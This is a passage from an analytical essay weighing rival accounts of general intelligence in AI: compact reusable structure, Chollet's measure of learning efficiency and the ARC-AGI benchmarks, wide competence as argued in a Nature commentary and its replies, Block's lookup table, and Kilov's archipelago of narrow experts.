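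This is close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because it identifies a few internal patterns and shows that changing them changes the behaviour. The copying mechanism is also more economical than memorised sequences would be. But the models are small and the tasks are simple, so the result is better evidence of emergent capability than of emergent intelligence.

An earlier and better-known case involves the board game Othello. Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only on lists of legal moves. They found that its internal activity represented which squares were occupied and by whom, although it had never been shown a board. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as a possible example of emergence through compression, because the state of 64 squares summarises a long list of moves.

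They consider the evidence weak that the network used this representation to predict legal moves. They also cite a later analysis which concluded that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules that each cover certain situations. Both readings could be partly right, since many such rules might together work out the state of the board, and the rest of the network might then use that compact result. Researchers could test this by altering the represented board and checking whether the predicted moves change to match it across a wide range of positions, though even a clear success would be evidence about only one game.

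Krakauer and colleagues also cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal steps behind a model's answers. The Anthropic researchers found the mechanisms strikingly complex even in simple cases, and thought that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe them faithfully. Krakauer and colleagues compare this to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly complicated way. However, the study also reports internal features that the model shares across languages. To the extent that the model represents an idea once and uses it in several languages, it is reusing structure.

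A network's complexity is weaker evidence against compact structure than it seems. A complete description of a network could be enormous even if a few variables predicted what mattered, as they do for a fluid. The main difficulty for defenders of language models is finding those variables.

Other studies have found candidates for this reused structure. Berti and colleagues describe work by Chen and others on 20 openly available models and six languages. Fewer than one per cent of the neurons were specifically related to language, and some of these were active in all six languages. Switching off the shared neurons harmed the models more than switching off those tied to a single language, and the difference was larger in more recent models.

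A study by Yang and colleagues, also in Berti and colleagues' survey, comes closer to reasoning. In one task, models had to work out whether the third word in a group repeats the first, as in the pattern ABA, or the second, as in ABB. Some attention heads turned the words into abstract variables, in effect "A" and "B". Later heads used the variables to complete the pattern, and others converted the result back into a word. The variables hardly depended on the particular words, and a simple decoder could identify them with over 98 per cent accuracy for words it had never encountered. Yang and colleagues found this three-stage arrangement in models from three families and in three kinds of task, including verbal analogies. Four older and smaller models mostly lacked it and did badly on the pattern task.

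Training can also reveal shared structure by damaging it. Elhady and colleagues gave an English-centred model further training, using only Basque text for one version and adding some English for another. Both became equally good at predicting Basque, but only the mixed version improved sharply on multiple-choice tests. The Basque-only version had rapidly lost most of its ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt. Losing that one ability seems to have held back its performance on many questions, which we would not expect if each answer had a separate mechanism.

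### Verbal instruction

Krakauer and colleagues give a further reason to think that human understanding is special. They cite a 2024 study by Courellis and colleagues in which learners must master two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Each set applies in a different hidden context, so a learner who works out the context can use the right set. Through trial and error, both monkeys and people can develop an organised pattern of activity across many neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that lets them infer the context. People can also develop this pattern within minutes by listening to an explanation, while monkeys need laborious training.

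Krakauer and colleagues take this as an example of a high-level description having causal effects. A sentence about symbols and contexts changes the arrangement of activity in a large population of neurons, and the speaker doesn't need to know anything about neurons. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated anything like this in a language model.

The comparison leaves out the years a person spends learning the language before they can understand the explanation in minutes. A language model also does most of its learning in advance, and can then often carry out a new task from a description. Wei and colleagues describe models that gained this ability after further training on many tasks worded as instructions.

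Following an instruction doesn't prove that the network has reorganised itself internally, though. Yang and colleagues' result is closer to the human result, because the model forms abstract variables while reading a prompt, without any change to its parameters. But the model gets the pattern from examples, whereas the people got it from an explanation. A closer test would give a model Courellis and colleagues' task twice, once with examples alone and once with a verbal explanation, and check whether the explanation produced the same internal organisation that many examples did.

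### Whether intelligence has to be cheap

Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly and parsimoniously, with as little energy as possible, and they mention language models' heavy energy use as a mark against the models. But a method can be short to state, quick to run, sparing with energy or easy to learn, and these properties don't always occur together. The rule of the Game of Life is short, for example, but finding out where the R pentomino ends up took a long simulation. A table of sums is huge, but looking up one answer takes very little work.

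Low energy use seems the hardest of these to defend as part of the concept of intelligence. If a machine reproduced every step of a mathematician's reasoning but used a thousand times as much power as a brain, the analogies and proofs would be the same, and it would be odd to call the reasoning less intelligent. Krakauer and colleagues partly allow for this. They call compact, efficient solutions the hallmark of intelligence for "our cognitively limited species", but accept that very many problems may require brute force.

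The case for compactness is stronger, because compactness can affect what a system is able to do next. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026), a preprint from a small company, gives a toy example in which agents receive two bits of information, only one of which determines the right action. One agent learns the rule, and another memorises all four combinations. Both are right every time in training, though Djordjevic estimates that the memoriser uses 50% more energy. In new environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information, the rule learner still always succeeds, while the memoriser's score drops to 0.54.

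Djordjevic designed the example to make this point, so it is weak evidence of how often real systems behave this way. But it shows why one should measure capability and efficiency separately, as he proposes. The memoriser failed because it had stored the irrelevant bit along with the useful one, not because it used more energy.

Any finite system that faces enough variety, whether human or machine, has to find compact methods. There are 10²⁰ possible sums of two numbers below ten billion, for example, and no machine that anyone could build would store them all separately. A bigger memory only delays the need for shorter methods, which may be why a very large model can manage without compact structure on some tasks but not on others. The most defensible version of Krakauer and colleagues' criterion therefore drops energy use and keeps the requirement of structure that the system can reuse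 and modify.

### Whether language models meet the criterion

Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergent intelligence is "unproven" in language models. They also make the bolder claim that there is little reason to expect it, since developers have mostly trained overparameterised models for capability, with benchmarks as the target.

Newer evidence weakens the bolder claim. A model that turns words into variables, works on the variables and turns them back into words does something a vast collection of calculators would not. Neurons that serve several languages, and whose loss does disproportionate damage, also look like reused structure. Berti and colleagues, who adopt Krakauer and colleagues' criterion, conclude that language models that solve abstract reasoning tasks develop genuine symbolic computations. They also note that researchers have not yet applied the criterion to most of the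 137 emergent abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued.

The evidence better supports the cautious claim. Finding the same kind of mechanism in three tasks does not show that one mechanism serves all three. In a stronger experiment, researchers would alter a single internal structure and predict the effects on problems as different as those to which physicists apply the inverse square law. They would also show that a small change to the structure produced a new ability. None of the results above comes from such an experiment.

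The answer may also vary with the task. In another study that Berti and colleagues describe, Wang and colleagues compared the outputs of Pythia models with their training text. As the models grew, their answers to trivia questions followed the frequencies of related phrases in that text more closely, while their translations and answers to mathematical word problems followed them less closely. The same model can apparently do "more with more" when it recalls facts and something closer to "more with less" when it reasons.

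## The view that generality is efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks

Krakauer and colleagues look inside a system for compact structure that it can reuse. The AI researcher François Chollet instead considers how much information a system needs to do something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for its initial knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. Reusable structure would help a system learn efficiently, but the definition doesn't require it.

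### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that we can't judge a system's intelligence from its skill at a task unless we know where the skill came from. Developers can make a program as skilled as they like by writing their own knowledge into it. Early AI researchers hoped that a machine would need something like human intelligence to play chess well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by relying on what its engineers had worked out about chess, but neither the machine nor its methods were much use outside similar board games.

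A developer can also make a program more skilled by giving it more training data. A program can, for instance, store its examples and, in each new situation, return the answer to the most similar one. More examples improve its answers without changing how it learns.

Skill at chess tells us something about a person's ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess openings and nobody can practise for ten thousand years. Neither limit necessarily applies to a machine.

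### Levels of generalisation

Chollet ranks systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible game. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known kind, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs after training on many similar ones.

Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before. In 2019 Chollet knew of no example outside living things. He uses "generality" only for extreme generalisation across the range of tasks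 that humans might face.

A situation can be new to a system but not to its developer. The photograph sorter receives new pictures every day, but its developer knew that each would show a cat or a dog, and chose the training pictures accordingly. Chollet calls the ability to handle such situations system-centric generalisation. Developer-aware generalisation means handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. It is the better test of intelligence, since otherwise a system could get credit for its developer's foresight. For people, the equivalent of the developer is evolution, and people can learn to drive or do algebra even though evolution did not prepare them for either.

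### The formula

Chollet measures the information in an object by its algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Let S be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill at a task, and let H(S) be its length. H(S | X), read "H of S given X", is the length of the shortest program that produces S when X is already available.

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning. If I₀ is the system in its initial state, then

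P = [H(S) − H(S | I₀)] / H(S)

Experience is the relevant information that the training data offers and the system does not yet have, added up over all the steps of training. If Iₜ is the system at step t and dₜ is the data it receives then,

E = Σ [H(S | Iₜ) − H(S | Iₜ, dₜ)] / H(S)

Irrelevant data adds nothing to E. Nor does repeated data, if the system learned from it the first time.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the system's initial state and F, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training data:

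GD = H(S | F, I₀) / H(S)

If the simplest program that fits the training data also works everywhere else, generalization difficulty (GD) is zero, and the system can succeed without going beyond its training.

The scope is the set of tasks on which we judge the system. Each task has a value ω, which the assessor chooses, and a required level of skill θ. The system might meet the task through various courses of training, each with a probability p. Chollet's formula is then

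Intelligence = average over the scope of [ω × θ × Σ (p × GD / (P + E))]

where the sum covers only the courses of training that bring the system up to the required skill. In words, a system is intelligent to the extent that it turns a little information into skill at valuable tasks that go well beyond what it was told.

### Ten examples against ten thousand

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, and two learners, A and B, each start with 20 of those bits. Ten examples contain the other 80, eight in each. The simplest program that fits the examples is a shortcut that fails elsewhere. With only that shortcut and their initial knowledge, the learners would still be 50 bits short of the solution, so GD is 50/100, or 0.5, for both.

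A learns all it can from each example the first time it sees it, so its experience is 80 bits and E is 0.8. B has to see the same ten examples a thousand times each to reach the same skill, which makes 10,000 showings. At first, each showing contains eight bits that B lacks, and by the end almost none. If that number falls steadily, it averages four bits per showing, so B's experience is 40,000 bits and E is 400.

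The developer of a third learner, C, built in 90 of the 100 bits. C also needs ten examples, but has only ten bits left to learn from them. If the shortcut leaves C five bits short, ω and θ are set to 1, and each learner has only one course of training, the scores are as follows.

| Learner | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 examples | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: 10,000 examples | 0.2 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.00125 |
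| C: 10 examples, mostly built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three end up equally skilled, but A scores 400 times as high as B and ten times as high as C. C needed no more examples than A, but most of its skill came from its developer. If B's 10,000 examples had all been different, the simplest program that fitted them would probably have been closer to the real solution. That would have lowered GD, and therefore the credit B got for succeeding.

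### What nobody can compute

These numbers are easy to work with only because they are invented. No algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every possible output, because ruling out a shorter program may require knowing whether it ever finishes running. For much the same reason, no algorithm can tell whether any given pattern in the Game of Life will settle. GD, P and E all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute any of them exactly in general.

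File compression gives only an upper limit on a length. P and E depend on differences between lengths, and the difference between two upper limits can be too high or too low. Chollet suggests using a computable approximation in a practical version of the measure, and he concedes that priors are impractical to quantify. Someone would have to write out everything in a newborn's brain that helps with a given puzzle. They would also have to estimate the probabilities of different courses of training and choose ω, θ and the scope, which are not measured.

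### A thermostat that learns

The formula can still give clear answers in simple cases. The manufacturer of an ordinary thermostat built in the whole rule for switching the heater, so P is 1. The thermostat learns nothing and has nothing left to work out, so E and GD are both zero. Its score is therefore zero however well it holds the temperature, even with a window open.

A learning thermostat spends a fortnight recording when people turn the heating up and down, then follows their schedule by itself. Suppose the schedule has four times, a morning and an evening time for weekdays and another pair for weekends, each falling in one of the day's 48 half-hours. That makes about 5.3 million possible schedules, so picking one takes about 22 bits. If the control program is 1,000 bits long, the developer supplied the other 978, including the idea that people's habits repeat every week.

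GD can't be more than 0.022, because only 22 bits are missing. The household has to supply those bits, so P and E together come to at least 1, and the score is at most 0.022. The score is probably much lower, since in a regular household the simplest rule that fits the fortnight is the schedule itself. The device learns something new to it, but only from a range its developer laid out in advance. Its average score would be close to zero over a scope that also included controlling humidity or making coffee.

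### The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks

Since nobody can calculate the terms, Chollet designed a test meant to hold priors and experience roughly equal for everyone who takes it. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain that each puzzle has a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, usually about three. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts and no credit for a nearly correct answer. In one puzzle from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), short red lines act as mirrors, and the solver has to draw the reflections of some blue shapes.

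Each puzzle provides only a handful of pairs, which limits how much experience a solver can get with its rule. The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and can be counted. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the official scores come from private puzzles to stop developers from preparing for them.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder puzzles, in which several rules may interact or each step may depend on the one before. For every puzzle, at least two ordinary people found the solution. But according to Vahdati and colleagues, the average person solved about 60 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles they tried, and the average online worker in another study solved 77 per cent of a public set from ARC-AGI-1.

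Language models' scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024, Chollet said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). That December OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Vahdati and colleagues put the cost of o3 at $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent for about $12 a puzzle, though they attribute most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

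Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. The winner of its 2025 competition, which limited computing power, scored 24 per cent at $0.20 a puzzle, and the fourth-placed entry scored below 7 per cent. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent at $0.81 a puzzle, and 54 per cent at $31 with added software that made it check and revise its answers. By February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent at under $14. In July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. That month The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described a rival model that passed 90 per cent on both at a "negligible" cost per puzzle.

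These results show that models can work out the rules of puzzles that neither they nor their developers had seen, more reliably than the average person. The results are much weaker evidence of intelligence on Chollet's measure, because the benchmark controls how many examples come with each puzzle but not what a model has already learned. For example, o3 had trained on the public puzzles. Chollet and colleagues also noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while reasoning about a grid of numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colour scheme. They conclude that models now overfit both benchmarks, accidentally or not, but can't say by how much.

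The cost per puzzle doesn't establish how efficiently a system learns either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* treats cost as a key measure of efficiency, but Chollet's formula has no term for money or computation, and a system can be efficient in one sense but not the other. The 2025 competition winners were cheap to run, but Vahdati and colleagues note that they needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles in training. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, had no training before it was given each puzzle. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card and solved 20 per cent of an ARC-AGI-1 set and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC is much less skilled than the commercial models, but it may well be the more efficient learner in Chollet's sense.

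Chollet admitted in 2019 that ARC did not measure how much generalisation each puzzle required, and that it might not capture Core Knowledge well. In December 2024 he suggested instead that we would know general intelligence had arrived when people could no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. ARC Prize has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness.

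### Which priors to count

A system's score depends on when we start counting its experience. Chollet and colleagues call Core Knowledge a prior, but they also say that children acquire it, typically before the age of four. By that age, a child has spent thousands of hours handling objects and looking for them. If we start counting at birth, some of this knowledge counts as experience, but if we start at the fourth birthday, all of it is a prior. For a language model, we could start with either the untrained network or the finished product.

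The choice of when to start counting matters because P can never exceed 1, while E has no upper limit. Suppose a new task shares half its solution with the task that B learned so slowly. That half might add about 200 to E if counting starts before B's training, but it adds only 0.5 to P if counting starts afterwards. A developer could therefore make a very wasteful learner look efficient by starting the count after its training.

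Chollet answers that testers should state which priors they assume and compare systems that share them. This works for two versions of one program, because a developer can inspect their starting points. Comparing a person with a language model is much harder, because nobody can remove what the model learned from text about grid puzzles, or have the person read all the same text.

### Whose tasks make up the scope

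The formula also leaves people to choose the tasks and their values. If the scope were finding moths in the dark by their echoes, bats would do very well and humans very poorly. Chollet accepts that his measure is centred on humans. He argues that some choice of scope is unavoidable, because no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem (the "no free lunch" theorem), and that human tasks are the ones on which we know how to recognise intelligence.

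That seems a reasonable defence, provided people report the scope along with the score. It would be misleading to call a machine more intelligent than a bat without saying at which tasks.

The averaging causes more trouble for measuring generality. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) adopts Chollet's definition and infers that a more intelligent system is also more generally intelligent, so that generality is a matter of degree. The formula supports treating generality as a matter of degree, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent system is more general. A system that scores 0.9 on half the tasks and zero on the others averages 0.45, which is higher than the average of a system that scores 0.4 on every task. To know how many kinds of problem a system can learn, we need the separate scores as well as their average.

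### Slow learners

Learner B scores very badly, but given enough time and data it might master every task in the scope. It would then be able to do everything A can do, and many people would call it generally intelligent. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in the form of a dialogue, one speaker has a similar doubt. He or she accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea of intelligence reduces to it.

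Chollet would answer that B's competence comes from long training and shows little about how B will handle something new. If a pump fails on a spacecraft in a way nobody planned for, the crew can't practise on 10,000 similar failures. A learner that needs only ten examples has a much better chance of fixing it, and one that can work from a single example has a better chance still.

This answer is persuasive where examples are scarce, but they are often plentiful. If B can practise in a simulator at a thousand examples a second, it finishes in ten seconds, while a person who spends a minute on each of ten examples takes ten minutes. The formula ranks the person far higher, which is right if the question is how much each learner gets out of an example. For someone who only wants the task done, B is the better choice. B's practice may also make later tasks easier to learn, so that its initial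 need for many examples matters less with each new task. Efficient learning therefore seems to be strong evidence that a system can cope with the unfamiliar, but a system can become widely competent without it when it can practise quickly on many examples.

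## The view that general intelligence is wide competence, however produced

On a simpler view than Chollet's, learner B is generally intelligent if it does enough different things well, no matter how slowly it learned them or whether it relies on a few compact ideas or many special tricks. People judge one another in roughly this way. An employer doesn't need to know anything about a new employee's neurons, or how long she studied, to see that she can handle many kinds of problems.

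### The case that current AI already qualifies

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They argue that it does, and they informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, explains that they look for both breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within each.

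Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is the Turing test level, which requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Johnson mentions a test reported in March 2025 in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any human has made. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and they point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

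Under their definition, a generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass humans. It also doesn't need a body, goals of its own or the ability to learn quickly. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reasons. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this didn't make him less intelligent. The oracle at Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked, would be intelligent even though it never acted on its own initiative. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took one year.

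The chess example contradicts Chollet, who would reply that the two masters might perform very differently at a game neither has played. Chen and colleagues could answer that we should then test them on new games. That seems reasonable, but it makes the ability to learn part of the competence we are measuring.

In a comment on the Daily Nous page, Daniel Story noted that the definition seems to shift. Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by what humans can do, then say that requiring control of a body, which humans have, is an anthropocentric bias. They could restate the claim as competence at almost all the tasks that people can do through text, which would be consistent but a smaller claim.

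### The published replies

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their short reply in *Nature*. They argue that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of this. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on very similar material. The reply cites medical studies in which models answered correctly even when important inputs were missing, yet became unstable when researchers changed the conditions slightly.

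This part of the reply is compatible with the view that wide competence is enough. If a model's skill collapses after a small change, its competence was narrower than its scores suggested. The disagreement is about how hard the tests should be, and better tests or better models could settle it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they have never seen, but nobody concludes that they reason flexibly about people. In another experiment, humans and language models often reached the same verdicts about the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give a confident verdict even if the input pointed out the uncertainty.

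The news experiment is good evidence that the models judged differently, but the difference is visible from the outside. A test that scored confidence as well as verdicts would have detected it. The pigeons are similar, because we could find the limits of their ability by giving them other tasks. So far, neither case requires us to look inside.

In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) bases his argument on how language models work internally. Chen and colleagues compare humans and language models as black boxes, which we judge by their outputs. Vannacci replies that only the human mind is a black box, because we know that language models work by statistical prediction of the next token. He thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism can't fully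 account for what it does.

Vannacci's test is too strict. If neuroscientists one day fully explained the brain, humans would fail it, even though their abilities would not have changed. Behaviour that a system's mechanism could never explain would require something close to strong emergence. Also, "it predicts the next token" probably doesn't explain much, because it describes what the model's training rewards but not how the model gets a geometry problem right.

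A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objected that comparing models with humans is unfair because models have access to far more data, memory and energy than any human. The commenter suggested comparing them with a human who has the same resources, and likened the current comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. The objection is sensible if we want to know how efficient the models are, but defining general intelligence by competence leaves efficiency out.

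### Scales of breadth

*Turing cycles* (2026), a short philosophical reply to Chen and colleagues, calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to their question may be yes in one sense and no in another. One way to handle this is to grade systems instead of sorting them into two groups.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of this kind in *Levels of AGI*. It rates depth from Emerging, through Competent, Expert and Virtuoso, to Superhuman, separately for narrow and general systems. Competent means at least as good as the median skilled adult. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models at Emerging AGI, and that no deployed system had reached Competent AGI when they wrote. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes their verdict as "Competent"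 narrow AI. Both descriptions can be right, because a model can write short essays as well as a skilled adult and still fall short of that level across a wide range of tasks.

Someone still has to choose the tasks when using a scale, but a scale makes some disagreements easier to state. For example, two people could agree on a model's level in every field and disagree only about which level should count as "general".

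David Krakauer, one of the three proponents of the compact-structure view, thinks that much of this debate overlooks what psychologists mean by general intelligence. They base the concept on how test scores are related, rather than on a count of abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. Krakauer looked for such a factor in language models by treating each model as a person taking the tests. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation.

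Krakauer also compared models from different periods on four benchmarks. The figure was 92 per cent for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent for those from September 2024 onwards, when developers introduced models specialised in reasoning. He warns that the later group, with just four models, is too small to confirm a change. He also acknowledges that newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, which alone would make the scores rise together.

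The psychologists' factor also can't measure how broad any one system is, because it describes variation among many test-takers. If every model got full marks on every test, there would be no variation and so no factor, yet each model would be as broad as the tests could measure.

### Block's lookup table

In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an older objection to defining intelligence by performance. A large enough lookup table could handle any typed conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. The best-known version of this objection is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

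Block imagines a Turing test that lasts an hour. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in that time and in which the second party's remarks all make sense. To keep the answers consistent, they might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They put the list into a simple machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one at random again, and types its fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

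The machine responds sensibly to anything the judge could type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and repeats each one's moves against the other. Once we know the method, the brilliant moves are no longer evidence that the man is brilliant. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

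He doesn't require a system to think as humans do. Martians with very different mental processes could be intelligent. He concludes only that some kinds of process, such as looking up stored conversations, rule out intelligence.

The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate that assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour of conversation. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He notes that the machine could save space by storing a tree, with one reply for each series of remarks the judge might have made so far. The table shows how the number of replies in such a tree depends on how many remarks the judge can choose from at each turn.

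| Exchanges | 2 possible remarks | 1,000 possible remarks | 10¹⁵ possible remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 6 | about 10⁶ | about 10³⁰ |
| 5 | 62 | about 10¹⁵ | about 10⁷⁵ |
| 10 | 2,046 | about 10³⁰ | about 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 50 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵⁰ | about 10⁷⁵⁰ |

If the judge can say anything meaningful, the tree has more branches than the observable universe has atoms (roughly 10⁸⁰) from the sixth exchange onward. A large data centre could probably store the tree for the whole hour if the judge could only say yes or no. The variety of possible inputs makes the machine impossible, as it would a table of every sum of two large numbers.

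In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses physics to limit how long a machine could pass a Turing test by looking up memorized responses. A given volume of space can hold only so much information, and a machine needs time to fetch it from far away. In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, he puts the limit at a few seconds at most.

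Block expected this reply. He is arguing about what the word "intelligence" means, so his machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could ever build it. He also discusses a proposal to define intelligence as sensible conversation produced without an exponential explosion of search. This definition would exclude his machine, but only by adding a condition on what happens inside it, which is what he had been arguing for.

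Drew McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), holds that the argument works only if, among other conditions, the table is not the work of sentient beings who act out the responses to every possible input. Block's programmers seem to break this condition, since they think through every answer in advance. Block holds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come about by a cosmic accident.

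Block seems right about the concept. If an accidental table could hold a perfect conversation, it would be strange to call it intelligent. But this weakens the argument in *Nature* much less than Maudlin suggests, because Chen and colleagues also treat behaviour as evidence. If a real system copes with hours of varied questions, we can be sure that it isn't looking up whole conversations, since no such table fits in the universe. It must be doing something that needs less storage, but the physical limits on tables do not rule out a vast number of narrow methods, each covering many inputs.

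### Kilov's archipelago of experts

Kilov argues that a vast number of narrow methods would be enough for general intelligence. He is replying to the view that intelligence is compact structure reused across problems.

1. Human expertise consists mostly of narrow patterns that a person has accumulated through long practice.
2. We call this expertise intelligent.
3. An artificial system made of millions of narrow modules would produce its performance in the same way.
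4. So, to be consistent, we should call that system generally intelligent.

For the first step, Kilov relies largely on studies in which experts lose their advantage outside their speciality. He also discusses a chess tournament that Garry Kasparov organised in 1998, in which each player had a computer partner. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten one of his opponents 4–0 in ordinary chess. The same opponent held him to 3–3 when both had computers to work out the tactics. Kilov infers that much of Kasparov's superiority came from calculating and recognising patterns, which a machine could take over. He adds that it would be absurd to deny on these grounds that Kasparov's chess was intelligent.

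Creative work may look like a counterexample, because some scientists seem to make one discovery after another by applying deep principles. Kilov cites the theory that people produce many ideas with little foresight about which will succeed, then keep the good ones. On this theory, a scientist with several great discoveries may partly have been lucky. He compares this to coin tossing, saying that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get at least 15 heads. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens his point because luck alone would then produce more apparent geniuses.

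Kilov calls the resulting picture an archipelago. One module might diagnose diseases of the retina, another might plan supply chains and a third might read legal documents, with no principle connecting them. He accepts that science has produced some unifying ideas, such as the inverse square law, but thinks they are unusual.

The first two steps are plausible, at least for much of what experts do, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the third. Kasparov's chess was intelligent, but it wouldn't be enough on its own to call him *generally* intelligent. He could also learn to drive, follow a film and write a book, and if he took up a new game he would start badly and improve. His expertise may be a collection of narrow patterns, but he also had the ability to acquire them. The argument treats the modules as the source of this ability, although its steps describe only what the ability produced.

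Kilov says that people typically learn to apply an idea in a new field by acquiring knowledge of that field, but he doesn't explain how an archipelago would do the same. Suppose it has a million modules and someone asks it to run a fish farm, which none of them covers. If engineers have to build another module, the general ability belongs to the engineers and the archipelago together. If the archipelago can build the module itself, it has a part or process that works for many different skills, which his description leaves out.

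Kilov could answer in two ways. The first is that with enough modules, an unfamiliar task would hardly ever turn up. The archipelago could then be extremely useful, and on the simplest version of the wide-competence view it would be generally intelligent. But the world keeps producing new tasks, so somebody would have to keep adding modules. The second answer, which uses his own account of creativity, is that an archipelago could try random changes to its modules and keep those that worked, with no unifying principle. That could give it new skills, though perhaps very slowly. It would then resemble a person in the respect that matters, but it would no longer be just a collection of narrow experts.

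### What an ant colony decides

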